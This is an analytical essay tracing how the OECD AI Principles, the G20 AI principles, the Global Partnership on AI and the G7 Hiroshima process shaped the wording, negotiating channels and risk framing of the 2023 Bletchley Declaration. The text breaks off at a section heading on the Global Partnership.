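# The OECD AI Principles, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7 Hiroshima Process as precursors to the Bletchley Declaration

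## The bodies, the kinds of text and the question

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the risks of artificial intelligence that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued on 1 November 2023 at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. It deals mainly with "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrow ones, that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Two days earlier, the Group of Seven (G7) had published the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. International work on AI policy was by then about seven years old and had taken place in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7, the Group of Twenty (G20) and the Global Partnership on AI. The question of what the 2023 texts took from this work is partly about wording, partly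 about which officials already knew each other, and partly about whether anyone in the older bodies had considered the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

### Four bodies

The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. Members send ambassadors to its governing Council. China is not a member, but OECD's *Members and partners* lists it as one of five "Key Partners", with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which join in policy discussions and statistical surveys. Non-members can also accept individual OECD texts, and the OECD calls any country that accepts a text, member or not, an adherent. When the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019, China did not sign up, but the 36 members of the time did, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial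 Intelligence* (2019).

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also attends. Russia was a member from 1998 until 2014, when the others expelled it over Crimea. China has never been a member. The group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). The country that holds the yearly presidency hosts the summit, organises the ministerial meetings, pays for the work and decides which outsiders to invite. Japan held the presidency in 2023. Sherpas, the officials who negotiate on behalf of heads of government, write the texts.

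The G20 includes China, India, Russia, Brazil and most of the other large economies. It is also informal, which a review by the South African Presidency (2025) defines as having no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. The review confirms that members decide by consensus. Any government can therefore hold up wording it dislikes, so any G20 text on AI is one that China has let through. At Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the previous month's OECD Recommendation.

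The Global Partnership on AI is the youngest of the four and the only one devoted solely to AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020, with a secretariat at the OECD, according to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It brings together governments and experts who take part as individuals. The Quint, an Indian news site, remarked on China's absence at the launch. Under the partnership's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a country wanting to join had to endorse the values of the OECD Recommendation, either by adhering to it or by accepting the same principles in an annex. Ministers of the member countries then decided on the application, by a two-thirds majority if anyone objected. Membership created no legal obligations. The partnership was to focus on applying existing principles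 "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and its work was to exclude national defence.

Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* gives an older count of 29 members. The partnership joined forces with the OECD in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries and the European Union, but China is still not a member. Its current rules, in *About our work, partnerships and governance*, are stricter on both points. An applicant must adhere to the OECD Recommendation itself, and every existing member must agree.

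### What the texts commit a government to

Everything these bodies have agreed on AI is soft law, meaning international commitments without legal force. The G7 and G20 could have made binding commitments only by drafting a treaty. The OECD Council can adopt decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but for AI it chose a recommendation. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes such a text as a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to implement. The Council also told its digital policy committee to report on the recommendation's results after five years, which is more follow-up than most summit texts receive.

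A leaders' statement rests on consensus alone. Warren and Koch (2025), in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*, count a document as a G7 communiqué only if all the leaders negotiated and agreed on it. They distinguish it from a chair's summary, in which the host may include views that some participants did not share. Communiqués are not legally binding, but the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* attributes their political weight to the members' combined size.

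The Hiroshima code differs in whom it addresses. In the G7 (2023) statement of 30 October, the leaders "welcome" the code and call on organisations that develop advanced AI systems to commit to applying it. Any promise to apply it would therefore come from a company. The leaders took on only a procedural task for their own governments, instructing ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

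A summit declaration such as Bletchley's is a political statement by the governments that attended one meeting, and there may be no standing organisation to check later what they did. How strongly it commits them depends on its wording. *Guide to climate negotiations terminology* (Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues, 2024) sets out conventions for climate texts that also work well enough for AI. "Shall" can create an obligation, "should" makes a recommendation, "will" makes a promise, and a phrase like "as appropriate" weakens the words around it. All five OECD principles use "should". No court will enforce a "will" in a political declaration either, but critics can hold a government to it more easily than to a "should". A preamble supplies context, and negotiators can put one party's preferred wording there without binding the others. According to the guide, a system of accountability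 does not make a norm more binding, though it probably improves compliance.

### Agreed language

Diplomats use "agreed language" to mean wording that governments have accepted in an earlier text. C-Fam's *The Importance of Consensus at the UN* explains that negotiators regard such wording as unobjectionable because governments have already accepted it, and so carry it into the next text. C-Fam is a socially conservative lobby group with its own reasons to dislike this practice. Its example is "sexual and reproductive health", a term that entered UN policy at a conference in 1994 and has stayed there despite objections from dozens of delegations. UN editing guidance makes reuse routine by advising delegates whose draft follows an earlier resolution to download the adopted version and work from that, which saves time and reduces errors.

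Summits leave little time for negotiation. Caixin Global's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018) reported that G20 sherpas usually get two days for the final bargaining. Argentina, the host that year, allowed three to four and started from a draft of as few as three pages, because several recent summits had gone badly. In a small case of reuse under such conditions, the G7's leaders on 20 May 2023 listed the same five subjects for talks on generative AI that their digital ministers had named on 30 April: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Both lists appear in a slide deck by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* ("On the Hiroshima AI Process", 2023).

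The best measurements of copying come from trade agreements. In *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal compared the labour and environmental clauses in a sample of 348 agreements from 1989 to 2009 by looking for shared sequences of five words. They considered two explanations for reuse. It may be efficient, because it reduces the work of drafting, spares negotiators from haggling over details, fits a country's existing laws and makes a clause's effects easier to foresee. Or powerful states may use standard text to impose their preferences, since a clause that looks routine also looks non-negotiable. They found support for the efficiency explanation and no systematic effect of power.

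Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig, who compared whole agreements, give more weight to power. According to the abstract of their paper, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least a hundred agreements take 80 per cent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty. Copying is most common among governments with few legal staff and among strong states that want to spread their own rules. The narrower study of labour and environmental clauses is probably the better guide for AI, because those clauses are vague and aspirational, much like soft law. However, most trade deals have few parties, while the Bletchley Declaration had to satisfy 28 countries.

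Clark and Pratt (2023) argue that the founders of new agreements also borrow text from established institutions to show that they do not mean to overturn the existing order, and accept less freedom in drafting in return. This motive would fit a British summit with no predecessor. However, Peacock and colleagues mention that standard wording can perpetuate a familiar but inadequate solution. Language from 2019 was easy to agree on in 2023, whether or not it described that year's models.

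### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why old proposals suddenly succeed. After interviewing people who worked on health and transport in and around the US federal government, he concluded that three things develop largely independently: the problems that officials attend to, the proposals that specialists work out, and the politics of the moment. A crisis or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period in which advocates can join the three. On this account, specialists usually attach a solution they have had ready for years to the problem of the day, rather than design one after the crisis. Kingdon was adapting the "garbage can" model that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972, in which people often have solutions before they find problems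 to apply them to.

Kingdon studied one national government, so his idea is only a hypothesis when applied to summit diplomacy. The release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in November 2022 may have opened the window. It was not a disaster, but within five months G7 ministers were citing the rapid spread of generative AI as a reason for talks. If the hypothesis holds, the texts of 2023 should consist largely of solutions that existed before ChatGPT, applied to a new problem. If the texts' main ideas came from companies and researchers outside the older bodies, those bodies matter less. The OECD writes of a "window of opportunity" in 2023, though only for updating its definition of an AI system.

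### From 2016 to December 2023

Most of the early dates below come from the OECD's background note to its Recommendation. The account of the steps towards the Global Partnership comes from the launch announcement, which the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore reposted as *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The dates of the Hiroshima process come from the Japanese ministry.

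| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The OECD holds a Technology Foresight Forum on AI |
| May 2018 | The OECD's digital policy committee agrees to form an expert group on AI principles |
| June 2018 | Canada and France announce an International Panel on AI, just before the G7 summit |
| December 2018 | Canada and France present the panel's mandate at a G7 conference |
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation on AI |
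| June 2019 | G20 leaders in Osaka welcome the G20 AI Principles |
| August 2019 | G7 leaders in Biarritz acknowledge the Canadian and French proposal, by now called the Global Partnership on AI |
| 15 June 2020 | The Global Partnership on AI begins work |
| 22 November 2022 | The Global Partnership's council approves new terms of reference in Tokyo |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
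| 30 April 2023 | G7 digital ministers agree to hold talks on generative AI |
| 20 May 2023 | G7 leaders in Hiroshima order the creation of the Hiroshima process |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven US AI companies make eight voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 7 September 2023 | G7 digital ministers issue a statement on the Hiroshima process |
| 9 September 2023 | G20 leaders in New Delhi reaffirm the principles of 2019 |
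| 9 October 2023 | The G7 consults companies, researchers and civil society in Kyoto |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders publish the Hiroshima code |
| 1 November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley Park issue the Bletchley Declaration |
| 8 November 2023 | The OECD Council revises its definition of an AI system |
| 1 December 2023 | G7 digital ministers agree a comprehensive policy framework |
| 6 December 2023 | G7 leaders endorse the framework |

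The OECD took a year to go from deciding to convene experts to adopting a text. The G7 took a little over five months to go from the Hiroshima summit to a code of conduct, on a newer and more contentious subject. One would expect drafters on such a short schedule to reuse existing wording.

### Three ways to be a precursor

An earlier process can give a later text its wording, a negotiating channel or an understanding of the risk. Each kind of influence needs its own evidence, because a declaration may repeat an earlier text's phrases without addressing the same concerns, and officials who have worked together for years may still write something new.

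A run of identical words is evidence of borrowing when it is too long or odd for two drafters to have written it independently. A shared word as common as "transparency" proves nothing, but mistakes can be strong evidence of copying. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) found annexes headed "Schedule of Colombia" in a 2008 trade agreement between Canada and Peru. Canada was negotiating with Colombia at the time and signed an agreement with it a week later, so the stray text came from a deal that had not yet been signed. Judging by the dates of signature would give the wrong direction of copying. The Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration were published two days apart, and the order of publication is almost no evidence of who drafted what first.

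A shared third source is harder to detect. Peacock and colleagues quote a sentence on favourable conditions for investors that appears at the same place in a 1989 treaty between Canada and the Soviet Union and a 2006 treaty between China and Russia. A treaty between Britain and India contains a close variant, so it is more likely that all three drew on a common stock of investment-treaty phrases, even though the dates and wording of the first two would also fit direct copying. Similarly, a phrase that occurs in both the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration may have reached each of them separately from the OECD Recommendation or the White House commitments. If Bletchley repeats a change that the G7 made to an older phrase, the wording probably came through the G7, but if it repeats only what the older source already had, the route remains uncertain.

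Evidence that one process influenced another through negotiation would include the same officials working in both, a working group that one set up and the other used, or a draft that passed between them. Overlapping membership is weak evidence, because the G7 countries belong to all four bodies and would have met at Bletchley in any case. The G7's October statement is somewhat stronger evidence. In it, the G7 told ministers to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership, which establishes a working link with both, but said only that it looked forward to the British summit, which shows no more than awareness of it. Where two processes share a position that neither passed to the other, the common source is likely to be a national ministry. France's presidential diplomatic adviser, for instance, is traditionally sherpa for both the G7 and the G20, so a French position that appears in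 both may have come from the same office. China's consent needs a separate explanation, since the G20 was the only one of the four bodies in which China had already accepted a text on AI.

To count as a precursor to Bletchley's understanding of the risk, an earlier text has to describe the same harm, arising in the same way from the same kind of system. The concern at Bletchley was frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the capabilities of frontier AI through misuse or loss of human control. The OECD's principle that AI should be "robust, secure and safe" covers a faulty medical device as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon, so it is not proof by itself that its drafters had the weapon in mind. The date of the version also matters. The Recommendation's provision for mechanisms to override or decommission systems that show undesired behaviour resembles the concern with losing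 control, but the Council added it in May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Stronger evidence of influence would be a citation, an expert who advised both processes, or the reuse of the older body's distinctive way of classifying the dangers. Without such evidence, similar descriptions may only mean that the G7's drafters and the British hosts had listened to the same companies and researchers.

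## Trustworthy AI: the OECD Recommendation of 2019

The OECD Recommendation grew partly out of a Japanese proposal to the G7. In April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, hosted her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu and asked them to work towards common principles for AI research and development. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a one-page handout for the meeting, listed eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant that humans should be able to control "the AI network system", because the ministry was thinking mainly of AI systems connected to one another.

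Some of the public concern behind the proposal was about machines escaping human control. Two weeks before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, and that a growing number of people wanted safeguards against programs "running out of control and harming humans". It also reported that Tokyo wanted rules that developers would have to comply with. Takaichi's actual proposal was milder. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a slide deck by a ministry official, describes it as a non-regulatory and non-binding framework and records that the other countries agreed to it. The Japan Times (2016) reported a more modest claim from Takaichi on the day, that she had general support for further discussion.

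An advisory group of 34 members and four advisers worked out the details, and the ministry released their draft guidelines in July 2017. The draft had nine principles, the eight from Takamatsu plus collaboration. Its wording on control, that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", was weaker than the handout's. *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, an article by the Tokyo law professor Kozuka, reports that the comments attached to the principle were more concrete. They recommended testing before use, human supervision, and countermeasures such as shutting a system down or cutting it off from the network. These measures address the kind of danger that governments discussed at Bletchley as loss of control. However, Kozuka also found that the guidelines carefully avoided the question of liability and did not mention enforcement. He suspected that the drafters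 partly wanted to offer a "safe harbour", so that a developer who followed the guidelines could at least show that it had no bad motive.

The draft then reached the OECD in Paris. G7 ministers meeting in Turin in September 2017 mentioned it as an example of the exchanges that had followed Takamatsu. A month later the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the OECD held a two-day conference on AI policy, where, according to Kozuka, two members of the advisory group presented the guidelines. The ministry's *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024) describes the OECD's whole study of AI as a response to the G7 discussions of 2016. The ministry has an interest in this account, but the sequence of events supports it. The ministry's *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting* page lists Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science and technology, as an observer, and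 the OECD held its first forum on AI the same year.

According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, the OECD principles reflect the eight Japanese ones. Most of the eight do appear in the 2019 text. Transparency and accountability kept their own headings, safety and security share one, and privacy, dignity and autonomy appear in a list of values. User assistance is no longer a separate principle, and controllability is missing, which matters more for the history of Bletchley. The nearest phrase is "capacity for human determination", which the OECD gives as an example of a safeguard for human rights and democratic values. A bank could meet that standard by leaving the final decision on each loan to an employee, even if nobody knew how to shut the system down. It is unclear why the term was dropped, but the idea returned in 2024 by a different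 route.

### The experts, the governments and the United States

The OECD's expert group had more than 50 members from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia. According to the OECD, it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The OECD list of participants includes an official of Russia's economic development ministry, a second Russian from a research institute and an official from Singapore, although neither country was an OECD member. Besides scoping the principles, the group worked out a common description of an AI system and the stages it goes through, which the OECD published separately.

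Government delegates in the digital policy committee drafted the Recommendation from the expert group's output, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the final text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, and 42 countries signed up.

The United States was among the countries that adopted the recommendation. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* noted its participation and the absence of China and some EU members, such as Bulgaria, Cyprus and Croatia. A news article, *America and its economic allies have announced five “democratic” principles for AI*, described the Trump administration as eager to form alliances on AI even as it put up barriers against some countries. The article contrasted the principles with China's use of face recognition and surveillance of ethnic groups.

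The text contained little that a government wary of regulation would object to. The preamble calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and it treats trust largely as a condition for getting people to use AI. It also refers to turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Washington therefore gave up little by signing, although the wording does not prove why it signed.

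By May 2019 the European Commission's own expert group had also used the term "trustworthy AI", in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Commission also backed the OECD principles, as the announcement on AIhub mentions. When the term appears in a later international text, it could therefore have come from the Commission's expert group as easily as from the OECD.

### What the Recommendation asks, and of whom

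Adherents are to "promote and implement" five principles, and the OECD calls on all "AI actors" to do the same. These are the organisations and individuals that play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate it. A bank that uses a credit-scoring model is an AI actor, as is the company that built the model. The loan applicant is only a "stakeholder", a wider category that includes everyone AI systems affect. The OECD therefore spread responsibility much more widely than Japan's draft, which had addressed only developers. But only governments signed the Recommendation, so it does not commit companies to following the principles.

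The 2019 version divides the lifecycle into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The phases often repeat and need not come in that order. Several of the principles apply "throughout" the lifecycle, so they apply before a system reaches any user.

The OECD does not define "human-centred". The term appears in the heading of the second principle, above a list of values such as dignity, privacy and social justice. The G7 ministers had used it differently at Turin, for "human-centric A.I. which drives innovation and growth in the digital economy". Japan's draft described a human-centred society as one in which everybody enjoys the benefits of AI while keeping their dignity and autonomy. None of these uses is mainly about keeping AI under human control.

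The five principles, with their headings of 2019, are as follows.

| Principle | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders | Pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities and creativity, inclusion of underrepresented groups, less inequality and protection of nature |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout the lifecycle, and put safeguards in place |
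| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Provide information so that people understand AI in general, know when they are dealing with it, understand an outcome that affects them and can challenge one that harms them |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | AI actors; one paragraph names only "AI systems" | Keep systems working properly and free of unreasonable safety risk, keep records of data, processes and decisions, and manage risk in every phase |
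| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Answer for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respect of the other four principles |

The second half of the Recommendation is for governments only.

| Recommendation | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment in research, including on social, legal and ethical questions, and in open datasets |
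| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Develop technology, infrastructure and ways of sharing knowledge, and give access to them; consider data trusts, through which people or organisations manage data jointly |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Help trustworthy systems move quickly from research into use, for instance through controlled trials; adapt rules to encourage innovation and competition |
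| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Give people the skills to use AI, support workers who lose their jobs, and see that the benefits are widely shared |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Share knowledge, support global technical standards and develop comparable measures of AI research and use |

The recommendations to governments are mostly about promoting AI and adjusting to it. Under recommendation 2.3, governments should review their regulation and "assessment mechanisms", but the stated aim is innovation and competition. None of the five recommendations involves a government examining a model before its release. Under 2.5, governments should also encourage international initiatives "to garner long-term expertise on AI". The OECD's background note gives one example, the International Panel on AI that Canada and France had proposed,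 and the Council told its committee to take such work into account.

### Safety as product safety

Principle 1.4 is the obvious place to look for an early version of the concerns of 2023. The principle calls for systems that are "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly and create no "unreasonable safety risk" in ordinary use, under "foreseeable use or misuse", and when conditions are difficult in other ways. The 2019 text does not define "robust", "secure" or "safe". OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a commentary that still discusses the principle much as it stood in 2019, explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. It includes risks to physical security among the safety risks. It refers to existing law, such as consumer protection, for what counts as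 unreasonable, and leaves governments to work out how far that law applies to AI. It gives cars and home appliances as examples of products that poor digital security can make unsafe.

Japan's 2017 draft described safety in similar terms. Developers were to consider that AI systems should not harm life, body or property "through actuators or other devices" (an actuator is a part that moves something). The comments, as Kozuka quotes them, mention automatic braking and the kinetic energy of actuators. When the OECD (2024) reported on how governments had implemented the Recommendation, all its examples of laws against unreasonable safety risks concerned self-driving cars. They came from Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom.

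The wording allows a wider reading. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with planning an attack is misusing it in a foreseeable way, and "throughout their entire lifecycle" would oblige the developer to consider this before release. But the OECD commentary ties risk to use, because different uses of AI present different risks and some need a higher standard of prevention. This approach suits a general-purpose model less well than a braking system, whose use is known in advance, because the model's developer cannot list its uses and the danger depends on what the model can do. The principles contain no method for assessing what a model can do, and they do not mention frontier risk.

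### The definition of an AI system, 2019 and 2023

On 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, the OECD Council replaced the Recommendation's definition of an AI system. The responsible committee had approved the draft on 16 October, so the change did not result from the summit. The old and new definitions differ in almost every phrase after "machine-based system".

| 2019 | 2023 | Effect |
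|---|---|---|
| "can" make predictions and so on | "infers" how to generate outputs | A description of how the system works replaces an ability |
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | People need not have spelled out the objective |
| no mention of input | "from the input it receives" | Input may come from people or machines |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "Content" brings in generative AI, and "such as" makes the list open |
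| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | The possibility of influence is enough |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing once in use |

The OECD gives reasons for most of these edits. It changed "real" to "physical" for clarity and to match other international texts, and added "content" to show that the Recommendation applies to generative AI. It calls the new phrase on objectives a clarification, but this understates the change. Under the old wording, a system with an objective that no human had set would not, strictly speaking, have been an AI system.

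An ordinary thermostat shows the effect of the word "infers" in the 2023 definition. It has a human-defined objective, the temperature on the dial, and makes a decision of a sort when it switches on the heating in a real room, so the 2019 definition, read literally, includes it. The 2023 definition excludes it if inferring means more than applying a fixed rule, because the manufacturer decided in advance which output follows each reading. A thermostat that learns when a household usually comes home probably meets both definitions.

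Spreadsheets are harder to classify. A formula that adds up a column produces no prediction, recommendation or decision, so it falls outside the 2019 list of outputs. The 2023 list is open-ended, so only the word "infers" now excludes the formula. A formula that fits a line to past sales and projects next year's makes a prediction for a purpose that a person chose, so it meets the 2019 definition if the forecast influences something. It also derives the slope from data, which statisticians call inference, so the 2023 definition may cover it too. The OECD approved an explanatory memorandum on the definition in December 2023, presumably because the two-sentence definition could not settle cases like this.

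A language model that a company has trained but not deployed matters more for Bletchley, where the idea of testing models before release was prominent. Under the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, such a model "can" make predictions but is not yet "influencing" any environment outside the laboratory. The 2023 definition requires only that the outputs "can influence" an environment. A model under test qualifies because it receives input and infers outputs from it. Whether a file of model weights on a disk is a "system" at all remains open, since it receives no input. The OECD's lifecycle suggests that both versions cover a model under test, since it lists verification and validation before deployment.

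An autonomous agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, fits the 2019 definition if one considers only the task its user gave it. But it may also adopt intermediate goals or act on tendencies acquired in training, which "human-defined objectives" does not describe well. The term "implicit objectives" in the revised definition describes them well, and the new wording on input allows for agents that take instructions from other software. The agent is not an AI actor under either version, because AI actors are organisations and individuals. Whoever develops, deploys or operates the agent remains accountable for its behaviour.

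The definition of an AI system has had the clearest influence on binding law of anything in the Recommendation. The OECD report of April 2024 records that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law adopted the updated version. This was very quick for international drafting, as less than six months had passed since the Council's decision. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology used the OECD's related scheme for classifying AI systems in its framework for managing AI risks. These borrowings give lawmakers a common idea of what they are regulating, but not common rules. The definition also doesn't separate more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones, since it covers sales forecasting tools and autonomous agents alike.

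### The G20 takes over the principles

China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia did not adhere to the OECD Recommendation in May 2019, but a month later, at the G20 summit in Osaka, all four joined in welcoming AI principles drawn from it. Japan, which had started the discussion in the G7 three years before, hosted the summit. The OECD had announced on the day the Recommendation was adopted that its principles would be part of the talks there.

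The G20 did this without asking anyone to join an OECD instrument. The leaders welcomed a separate set of "G20 AI Principles", so that a government could accept the ideas without becoming an adherent to the Recommendation. The degree of acceptance is a little uncertain, because the background note to the Recommendation says the leaders "welcome" the principles, while the OECD report of 2024 uses the stronger word "endorse". None of the four countries had become an adherent by December 2023, when the non-member adherents were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. China had thus accepted the principles but not the expectation that adherents do their best to carry them out, nor the OECD's periodic reports on whether they have.

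The principles were still useful to negotiators in 2023. British officials seeking China's signature could draw on wording about trust, transparency, safety and accountability that China had already accepted, and G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles in New Delhi eight weeks before Bletchley. But the principles are so broad that a government's acceptance of them gives little indication of whether it would accept anything more specific. Governments that agreed in 2019 that AI should be safe, with cars and appliances in mind, might still disagree in 2023 about who should test the most capable models.

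### Misuse, override and decommissioning: the revision of May 2024

The Council revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024, and this time the texts of 2023 influenced the OECD. In December 2023 the committee had sent adherents a questionnaire that included questions on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI models. The OECD took these questions from an earlier questionnaire for the Hiroshima process. The Japanese ministry, whose minister chaired the AI discussion in Paris, says the review was in line with the results of that process.

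Under the revised principle 1.2, AI actors' safeguards should also address risks from use outside a system's intended purpose and from "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". The 2019 text mentioned misuse only in principle 1.4, as one of the conditions in which a system should still function appropriately. The OECD explained the addition by noting that people can put adaptable systems to uses their designers never had in mind, and it gave cyber-attacks and the spread of false information as examples of malicious use. The OECD also replaced "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight".

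A new paragraph in principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD report recommended the paragraph in light of discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, and it named the British summit of November 2023, where this was a key topic. On this point, the OECD followed Bletchley. The comments to Japan's 2017 draft had already mentioned shutting systems down, but the report does not trace the paragraph to them.

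The paragraph is weaker than its subject suggests. The mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate", and the OECD does not say who should provide them. Its background note refers to decommissioning "by human interaction", but the paragraph does not mention humans. The term "undesired behaviour" is so broad that it could cover both a chatbot that insults customers and a model that works around its operators' instructions. The paragraph also gives no advice for cases where the operator cannot tell that the behaviour is undesired.

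Other changes were less closely connected with Bletchley:

- Principle 1.4 now covers unreasonable security risks as well as safety risks, and the integrity of information.
- Record-keeping and risk management moved from 1.4 to accountability, because the OECD had concluded that they apply to all the principles. Principle 1.5 also gained references to labour rights, intellectual property and "harmful" bias, where the old text had said just "bias".
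- The lifecycle became a single list of activities, which includes adapting an existing model to a specific task and ends with retiring or decommissioning the system.
- "Human-centred" left the heading of principle 1.2, which now begins with respect for the rule of law, though the word remains in the text below.

### General principles and national practice

A company that wanted to follow the 2019 principles would often not know what to do. Four of the five contain the phrase "consistent with the state of art", and three of those add "appropriate to the context". AI actors should manage risk according to "their ability to act". For a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the standard is that the risk must not be unreasonable, but the principles give no threshold, test or procedure for judging this. Two companies could release the same model with very different precautions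 and both claim to have complied. This is a serious weakness in a text for AI actors, and the lack of any sanction makes it worse.

The OECD replies that the generality is deliberate. It wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time" and left the detail to national law, technical standards and its own later guidance. In its announcement on AIhub, it pointed out that its privacy guidelines, which are also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a study of Japanese policy by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the governance debate after 2019 as moving "from principle to practice". The OECD has taken part in that move with guidance for multinational enterprises that supply inputs for AI, develop systems or use them. The guidance covers how to apply the principles together with the OECD's older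 guidelines on responsible business conduct.

The reply is persuasive about the definition and about the principles' use as shared headings. In *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024) used principle 1.4 as a framework for comparing AI rules across the world. But in such a comparison, the details a developer needs come from the national rules.

The OECD's 2024 report gives the fullest evidence of what governments did. In 2017 only a few countries had a national AI strategy. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had one, and three more were developing theirs. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by the adherents and the European Union. More than 300 related to principle 1.1 on growth and well-being, about 290 to research and development, and some 400 to the digital ecosystem. Italy, Lithuania, Korea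 and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on the principles, and according to the report, the cross-sectoral principles of Israel and the United Kingdom also reflect them.

These numbers show much activity, but they are poor evidence that the principles caused it. National contact points report their own countries' initiatives, and the OECD then matches them to its headings. The count for the digital ecosystem includes AI measures taken in response to COVID-19, which governments would almost certainly have considered without the Recommendation. Many would also have funded AI research without it. The statements from Italy, Lithuania, Korea and Türkiye are better evidence because the governments themselves name the principles as a source, but a government can draw on a principle in its strategy without changing what developers do.

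The report finds that adherents have made progress on safety, citing examples such as Canada's mandatory impact assessments for automated decisions by federal institutions, Turkish plans for a national data inventory and laws on self-driving cars. It does not measure whether AI systems became safer. The OECD concedes that governments rarely monitor and evaluate their own strategies, although it expects more of them to do so as the strategies mature. Its committee must next report to the Council by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision, and at least once every ten years after that.

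## An international panel of experts: the Global Partnership on AI

In 2018, Canada and France proposed a permanent panel of scientific experts that would review what researchers know about AI and report to governments. The G7, by contrast, is a forum where officials negotiate what their governments will promise. Unlike a regulator, a scientific panel cannot give companies orders or penalise them for refusing, so its influence depends on whether governments that disagree about policy will accept its account of the facts.

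The founders modelled the partnership on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IPCC works. Scientists in working groups assess the peer-reviewed literature and write a long report. Representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. The process usually takes five to seven years, so a panel that had started such an assessment of language models in 2019 would have reported in 2024 at the earliest. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

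### From the International Panel on AI to the Global Partnership

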